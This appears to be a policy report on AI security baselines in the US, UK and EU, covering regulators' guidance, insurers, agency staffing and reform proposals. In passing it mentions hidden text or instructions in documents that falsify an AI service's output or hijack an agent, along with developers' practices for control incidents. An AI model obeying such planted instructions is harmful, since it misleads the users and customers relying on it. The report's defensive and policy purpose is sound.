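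Regulators have used voluntary guidance in a similar way. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission pursue the hotel group Wyndham over weak data security. Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of what the law required. In rejecting that argument, the court cited, among other things, a guidebook the commission had published for businesses. The guidebook was not binding, but it advised against many of the practices the commission accused Wyndham of. The commission can also act against deceptive claims, including a company's false claim that it follows NIST's framework.

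No court appears to have used these bodies' AI publications to decide whether a company took reasonable care over AI security. The barge and hotel cases show how a judge might reason, but the first ruling could depend on another question, such as whether the model's developer owed any duty to a stranger or whether a contract limited its liability.

### Insurers and customers

Insurers can set conditions without waiting for a court. Rosanes (2026), in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*, observes that BOD 26-04 doesn't bind insurers but may become their benchmark. Cyber insurers have to decide which applicants are careful, and they can easily ask whether an applicant meets a published federal deadline.

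A company can lose its insurance cover by answering an insurer's questions carelessly. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued an electronics firm, International Control Services, which had stated that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Travelers alleged that the firm used it only to protect its firewall. The two agreed to cancel the policy, leaving the firm without cover for a ransomware attack it had already suffered. A company that tells its insurer it patches serious flaws within three days should check that it does.

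The three-day deadline is another benchmark that people could apply too widely. Wiley's lawyers call CISA's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worry that people will treat them as a schedule every organisation should follow. CISA encourages this to some extent by recommending similar measures to everyone, and CISA (2026) describes the directive's approach as a practical tool for any organisation. A large agency may have staff on duty all weekend, but a small manufacturer may have to stop production to install a patch. If an insurer or a claimant's lawyer cites the directive against such a firm, the firm can reply that CISA addressed it to federal agencies.

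Some insurers would rather exclude AI than set conditions for it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The Houston firm should read its policy before assuming that better security will protect it.

The simplest way to make an expectation binding is for a customer to write it into a contract. A bank might require its supplier to apply a named set of SP 800-53 controls, hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or report incidents within two days. If the supplier doesn't meet these terms, the bank can sue or switch to another supplier.

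### Britain and the European Union

The UK Code of Practice and the ETSI standard based on it are voluntary, but voluntary schemes can influence legal decisions, as they can in the United States. British data protection law requires "appropriate" security for personal data. In 2022 the Information Commissioner fined the law firm Tuckers £98,000 after a ransomware attack. Tuckers had taken about five months to install an important patch, and the commissioner compared this with the 14 days allowed under Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme backed by the NCSC. The commissioner could compare a company's AI security with the Code in the same way.

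The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres and many IT service companies under existing rules for essential services. As introduced, it would require a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, with fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The bill is not an AI law and does not require anyone to follow the Code. The Cabinet Office's promise to explore AI-related changes to the bill creates no obligation yet.

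The European Union has binding rules. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must adequately protect them against theft and attack, and must report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring will have to resist data poisoning and other attacks, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone those duties until at least December 2027. Since September 2026, a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required makers of digital products to report within 24 hours any flaws that attackers are actively exploiting.

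European standards can make compliance with such laws easier to prove. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has listed for the AI Act, authorities presume the company meets the matching requirement. Following the ETSI standard doesn't automatically create this presumption, because ETSI did not write it under the AI Act. A company can use the standard to organise its evidence, but it will still have to show that the evidence satisfies the Act.

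### The three firms

| Firm | Required | Prudent | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal cloud supplier | FedRAMP's controls and its new vulnerability rules; terms already in its contracts | Prepare for GSA's clause; get matching promises from its model developer | The joint guides from CISA and its partners; NIST's overlay outline |
| Houston property manager | Avoid the uses that Texas bans; report data breaches | Follow NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and generative AI profile; review the chatbot's answers | SP 800-53; an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
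| San Francisco developer | Publish and follow a framework under SB 53; report critical safety incidents; comply with the RAISE Act from January 2027 if it offers its models in New York | Follow the October incident practices; agree to CAISI testing; prepare for the NSA's review | Particular NIST guidelines, unless its own framework or a contract commits it to them |

For the cloud supplier, the nearest deadline is 7 December. If CISA added a flaw in the supplier's public web server to its catalogue a week later, and an automated attack could use that flaw to take over the whole machine, the supplier would have three days to repair it unless it had a valid technical reason not to. If a customer found that hidden text in a document could falsify the service's summaries, the three-day deadline wouldn't apply, because the catalogue lists specific software flaws and not a model's general behaviour.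 The supplier should still limit the damage and tell its customers, whose contracts may require it to. If it also sold to the Defense Department, it would have to check whether SP 800-171 applied and avoid building the service on DeepSeek.

The Houston firm has few duties that mention AI. Its most serious problem would be a thief getting the chatbot to reveal the Social Security numbers on 3,000 rental applications. The firm would then have to notify the applicants and the attorney general, and could face negligence claims. With 120 employees, it would need to have a recognised framework in place at the time of the breach to avoid punitive damages. It could reasonably spend its limited budget first on adopting that framework and on stopping the chatbot from reading old applications, which costs little and doesn't depend on any legal defence.

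The developer has more choice about its obligations than either of the others. It can join or refuse the government's testing and the NSA's review. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that companies that stay out of the review may be at a disadvantage for government contracts. The developer also writes the framework that California will hold it to. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to promise as little as the law allows, such as "appropriate controls" on access to its weights, while its engineers still require two people to approve access. The weights would be just as safe for now, but the company could later drop the second approval without breaking its framework.

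## Judging whether the baseline holds

A company can follow a guide on paper and still be easy to attack, or ignore it and still be secure. The baseline's success depends on whether organisations adopt it, whether outsiders can check that they have, whether it reduces harm, and whether the institutes and agencies update it as threats change.

NIST's *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) recommends starting with a "theory of change", an account of how a piece of work should lead to its goal. For a control overlay, experts would give their time (inputs), and NIST would hold workshops and draft the text (activities), then publish it (output). The bank would limit what its assistant can read (outcome), and thieves would steal fewer customer records (goal). If thefts didn't fall, evaluators could look for the step that failed. The bank might never have read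 the overlay, or it might have followed it and suffered an attack that NIST hadn't foreseen.

Lane designed the approach for consensus standards such as ETSI's, so using it for NIST's guidelines goes slightly beyond its intended purpose. As of January 2026, nobody had applied it to any standards.

### What would have happened anyway

Lane wants evaluators to compare the result with the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the standard. Suppose 100 banks adopt an overlay and their AI security incidents rise from 10 a year to 14, while incidents at 100 similar banks without it rise from 10 to 20. The overlay probably prevented about six incidents a year, because (14 − 10) − (20 − 10) = −6. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It suits AI security because attackers have better AI every year, so incidents could rise even where the guidance works.

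The comparison is only fair if the two groups of banks are alike, and firms that volunteer for a standard are often more careful already. The NCSC says that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of that difference may come from the controls and some from the kind of company that adopts them.

A legal cut-off can help separate the two. The Texas law that shields firms from punitive damages covers only those with fewer than 250 employees. A firm with 240 employees is probably much like one with 260, but only the smaller one has this reason to adopt a recognised framework. If firms just below the cut-off had fewer breaches than those just above it, that would be decent evidence that the incentive worked.

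### Adoption and outside checks

Lane told GovCIO Media & Research, in *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, that simply asking for standards will produce plenty of them, which doesn't mean anyone will adopt them. She suggests looking at downloads, citations, surveys of possible users, and whether companies' published documents match the standard. These are only clues, since a student can download a framework and a company can cite one that its engineers have never opened.

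Cyber Essentials gives some idea of how widely businesses adopt a voluntary scheme. It dates from 2014, has only five groups of controls and is a condition of some government contracts. Yet in the government's 2025 survey, only about 3% of British businesses said they followed it. The AI guidance is longer, newer and harder to follow, so small firms may be no more likely to adopt it.

Frontier developers are more likely to have read the guidance, but it's hard to tell whether it changed what they do. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for its model weights, including approval by two people for access and limits on data leaving its network. Both measures match the US institute's draft guide on misuse. But Anthropic had publicly recommended two-person control in July 2023, a year before the first draft of that guide. The match is therefore evidence that Anthropic and the institute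 agree, but not that the institute influenced Anthropic. Guidance based on what the leading companies already do can still be useful to less advanced companies.

Even a legal duty doesn't guarantee adoption, as government auditors found when they checked federal agencies' industrial equipment. Lane sees testing laboratories and certifiers as both a sign that people are adopting a standard and a reason for them to adopt it. Certifiers' checks are most reliable for servers, accounts and paperwork. An auditor can confirm that the bank tested its assistant against hidden instructions, but can't certify that the assistant will resist the next hidden instruction. The Pentagon has also paused its certification programme, which removes one reason for defence contractors to pay for outside checks.

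### Whether the guidance reduces harm

Lane found very little research on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals. For emerging technologies such as AI, she describes this research as scarce or nonexistent. One reason is poor data, and another is that people often treat publishing a standard as the goal.

A developer that follows the October practices on control incidents should notice and report more of them, so a rising count could mean that the practices are working. Evaluators would do better to count something that doesn't depend on the developer's own monitoring, such as breaches that victims discover, or to have auditors check a random sample of the logs.

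The new federal patching rules take effect on 7 December 2026, which gives FedRAMP a good opportunity to collect cloud suppliers' repair times from before and after that date and compare them. Faster repairs would show that suppliers had changed their behaviour, but not that attackers had stolen less. Lane advises evaluators to collect data before a measure starts, because they may be unable to reconstruct it later.

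A bill could eventually provide some of the missing data on AI. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a measure that would require NIST to set up a voluntary programme to track AI vulnerabilities and flaws, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### How fast the documents arrive

The table compares how long several texts took to become usable. The times are only roughly comparable because the starting points differ. For example, the British government had worked on its Code before it published the draft.

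| Text | Start | Usable version | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's patching directive | Executive order, June 2026 | June 2026 | 8 days |
| Practices for control incidents | NIST workshop, May 2026 | October 2026 | 5 months |
| UK Code of Practice | Consultation draft, May 2024 | January 2025 | 8 months |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Executive order, October 2023 | July 2024 | 9 months |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Act of Congress, January 2021 | January 2023 | 2 years |
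| NIST's control overlays for AI | Concept paper, August 2025 | Planned for 2027 | Over 15 months so far |
| CISA's incident reporting rule | Act of Congress, March 2022 | Not final in November 2026 | Over 4½ years so far |

CISA issued the directive quickly because it had a 30-day deadline and needed nobody else's agreement. The reporting rule would bind private companies, so CISA has to consult them and get the rule through White House review. The documents that bind industry most strongly may therefore take the longest to issue.

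AI models have become much better at hacking while NIST has worked on the overlays. Eight months after the concept paper, a model completed UK AISI's small, undefended test network for the first time. By the sixteenth month, two models had taken over a hardened one. In July, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. With that lag, abilities that only the best closed models had when NIST began would have become available to anyone who could download a model well before the first full draft.

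Slow revision harms some kinds of advice more than others. Computer scientists were recommending least privilege in the 1970s, and it is still the best protection the bank has against a hijacked agent. A list of attacks, a patching deadline or a threshold for dangerous hacking ability can go out of date within months. The agencies could put lasting principles in the documents that are slow to change and keep the rest in short ones that they revise often. CISA does something like this with its catalogue of exploited flaws, where a new entry can trigger a deadline without a change to the directive.

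### Money and staff

CAISI has to write guidelines, test models and study foreign competitors, and Congress gives it $10 million a year. A $10 million government loan spread over two years brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article also reports that UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. ABC News reports an eight-to-one funding ratio, which apparently leaves out the loan, so both accounts imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

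When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released its Mythos and Fable models, the companies' accompanying reports listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, its American counterpart, according to Transformer. CAISI has fewer people to do more jobs, but its staff are skilled. They found the serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and Transformer describes the centre's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington.

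CISA is much larger but has shrunk quickly. It had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 in the latest count reported by MeriTalk. In June 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin put the number at 2,200 and said the agency could work well with 2,800 if it had the right partnerships with states (CyberScoop). Growing from 2,200 to 2,800 would restore a little over half of the jobs lost since January 2025.

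Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) traces the cuts to Trump's anger at a former CISA director who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election, so they had little to do with AI. The administration has since sent mixed signals about reversing them. Its 2027 budget proposed eliminating nearly 900 more positions and cutting over $700 million, according to Greig's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (2026). But DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026) reports that by September about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance.

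Nobody outside CISA can say with much confidence how the losses have affected its work. In August several Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. In their letter, published by Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026), they complain that little is known about the effect on CISA's programmes. Greig reports that companies and local officials have told a senator that CISA is less responsive than it was. CISA still issued the patching directive in eight days and helped write the guidance on agents. A small team can write such documents, but CISA also needs staff available to answer questions when organisations such as water utilities apply them.

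### Leadership and independence

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of CAISI. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned. In their August letter, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP call his departure a resignation in one place and an ousting in another. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became acting head of CAISI and still held both jobs in November.

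The White House has taken a larger part in running the centre. In about April, Lutnick invited the president's science adviser and the national cyber director to help manage it. In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to those two men. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

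Moving closer to the White House could give the centre more influence. Fall reportedly received a briefing in June on what Anthropic's model could do, and his staff had apparently tested it days before the government forced the company to withdraw it. But Transformer found that the decision came mainly from a struggle among the president's advisers, in which the centre's evaluations counted for little. Staff who report to political advisers may also feel pressure to soften a finding about a favoured company or sharpen one about a company in disfavour, and the removal of Burns gives concrete grounds for that worry.

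UK AISI is also close to the centre of power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025. It works with the NCSC and contributes to other regulators' rules. That closeness alone therefore doesn't explain why the British institute publishes more about American models. It has more staff and steadier political support, and most of the companies it embarrasses are foreign. But its independence has no better legal protection, and a prime minister could move it to another department or close it in a reorganisation.

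CISA has also lacked a Senate-confirmed director for almost two years. Trump's nominee, Michael LoSapio, is the security chief of the data company Palantir. He promised senators an analysis of the "gaps" the cuts had left, according to *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026). At the same hearing, he denied that the Capitol was attacked on 6 January 2021. A Democratic and a Republican senator then planned to hold up his confirmation, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* reports (DiMolfetta, 2026). A delay could also affect staffing, because Mullin said in June that rebuilding the workforce would take about 12 months after the Senate confirmed a director.

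### When a minimum becomes the most that firms do

Some people object to setting a minimum because companies may treat it as enough. A firm that once spent heavily on security could cut back to whatever gives it a legal defence or satisfies its insurer.

Suppose seven of ten firms score 2 out of 10 for security and the other three score 8. If they all move to a minimum of 5, the average rises from 3.8 to 5 and most customers are safer. But if the three best firms are frontier developers guarding weights that foreign spies want, the public might be worse off, because the spies need to steal the weights only once.

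This is a good argument against giving every firm the same minimum, but a weaker one against having minimums at all. Congress told the Pentagon to set its strictest AI security requirements for the most capable systems, which avoids the problem if the department follows through. Courts can also find a company negligent even when it has followed common practice. Evaluators could test for the effect by checking whether the most secure firms cut back on security after a minimum is introduced, since an average across all firms would hide this.

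### When several texts overlap

The bank now has at least eleven American and joint documents to read, from the AI Risk Management Framework to the October practices, plus the British Code if it does business in Britain. A large bank can pay someone to compare them, but a small firm may read only the shortest one or none at all. Lane notes that following a single standard saves companies money, especially small and medium-sized ones, because they have to design for it and prove compliance only once.

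The overlap is partly reassuring, since the same agencies sign many of the texts and mostly give the same advice. The texts repeatedly recommend limiting access, keeping logs, recording where models and data came from, and testing before launch. A small firm that did these four things would be following much of the guidance, even without reading all of it.

There are also real conflicts between the documents. The May guidance recommends AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, while NIST's framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. The bank's loan agent would break the May guidance but could still satisfy NIST's framework. The agencies have to decide which advice takes priority, because more explanation won't resolve the conflict. They could also publish a short list of essential measures for AI, as the NCSC does for ordinary security with Cyber Essentials.

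### When testers depend on goodwill

Critics doubt that UK AISI and CAISI can make developers meet any requirement, because both institutes depend on the developers' cooperation. Strictly speaking, the critics are right, since both institutes can only advise. No one in the US government has to follow CAISI's advice either.

Still, an institute can influence a company without giving it orders. OpenAI repaired the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a day, and UK AISI has published results that developers might have preferred to keep private. This influence works best on companies that already care about their reputation for safety. It also depends on the institute being able to publish, so the June restrictions on CAISI's reports mattered more than they would have for a regulator with legal powers.

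In the United States, the bigger problem may be that the officials with power over AI models aren't the ones with the expertise to evaluate them. CAISI had tested Anthropic's models but couldn't restrict them, and the officials who could gave its evaluations little weight. A law that only strengthened the government's power to block a model could make this worse.

### Proposals for reform

The proposal with the broadest support is to put the American centre into law. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would do this, authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, and rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A statute would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish and might help it recruit people who want a stable job. But it wouldn't necessarily protect a director from dismissal, and the bill gives the centre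 no power over developers. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. If both chambers don't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI's budget. He withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer's sources say a House spending rule was also an obstacle. More money would let the centre test more models in more depth, and OpenAI has also asked for more support for it. But the centre's small role in June suggests that more money alone wouldn't ensure its views are heard.

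Some lawmakers would move the centre out of NIST, making it a separate agency within the Commerce Department or placing it in another department such as Energy. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with publishing bad news about an American product. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with weapons secrets. But the centre would lose its direct link to the people who write NIST's standards, and perhaps some of NIST's reputation for neutrality. A move would also take up the time of a small staff that has already had three leaders in a year. Under the committee's bill, the question would be studied first.

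A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have the centre license private auditors and require every frontier developer to use one. Audits would no longer depend on a developer's goodwill, and private firms could hire faster than the government. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient, a problem that financial auditing has never fully solved. Developers also wouldn't have to follow the auditors' recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws, and Transformer says this all but ended its chances in this Congress.

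Lawmakers could instead require developers to let government evaluators test their most capable models before release. This would cover companies that refuse to volunteer and protect evaluators from losing access after an unwelcome report. It would also require far more staff than CAISI has. If ten developers each released four covered models a year and a proper test took five people six weeks, testing would take 1,200 person-weeks a year, or about 25 full-time evaluators with no time for research or guidelines. Without those people, developers would either wait for a test or get a quick one that gave the public false confidence. Britain could provide the staff more easily, but it would have trouble enforcing such a law against a developer in California or Beijing that chose not to sell there.
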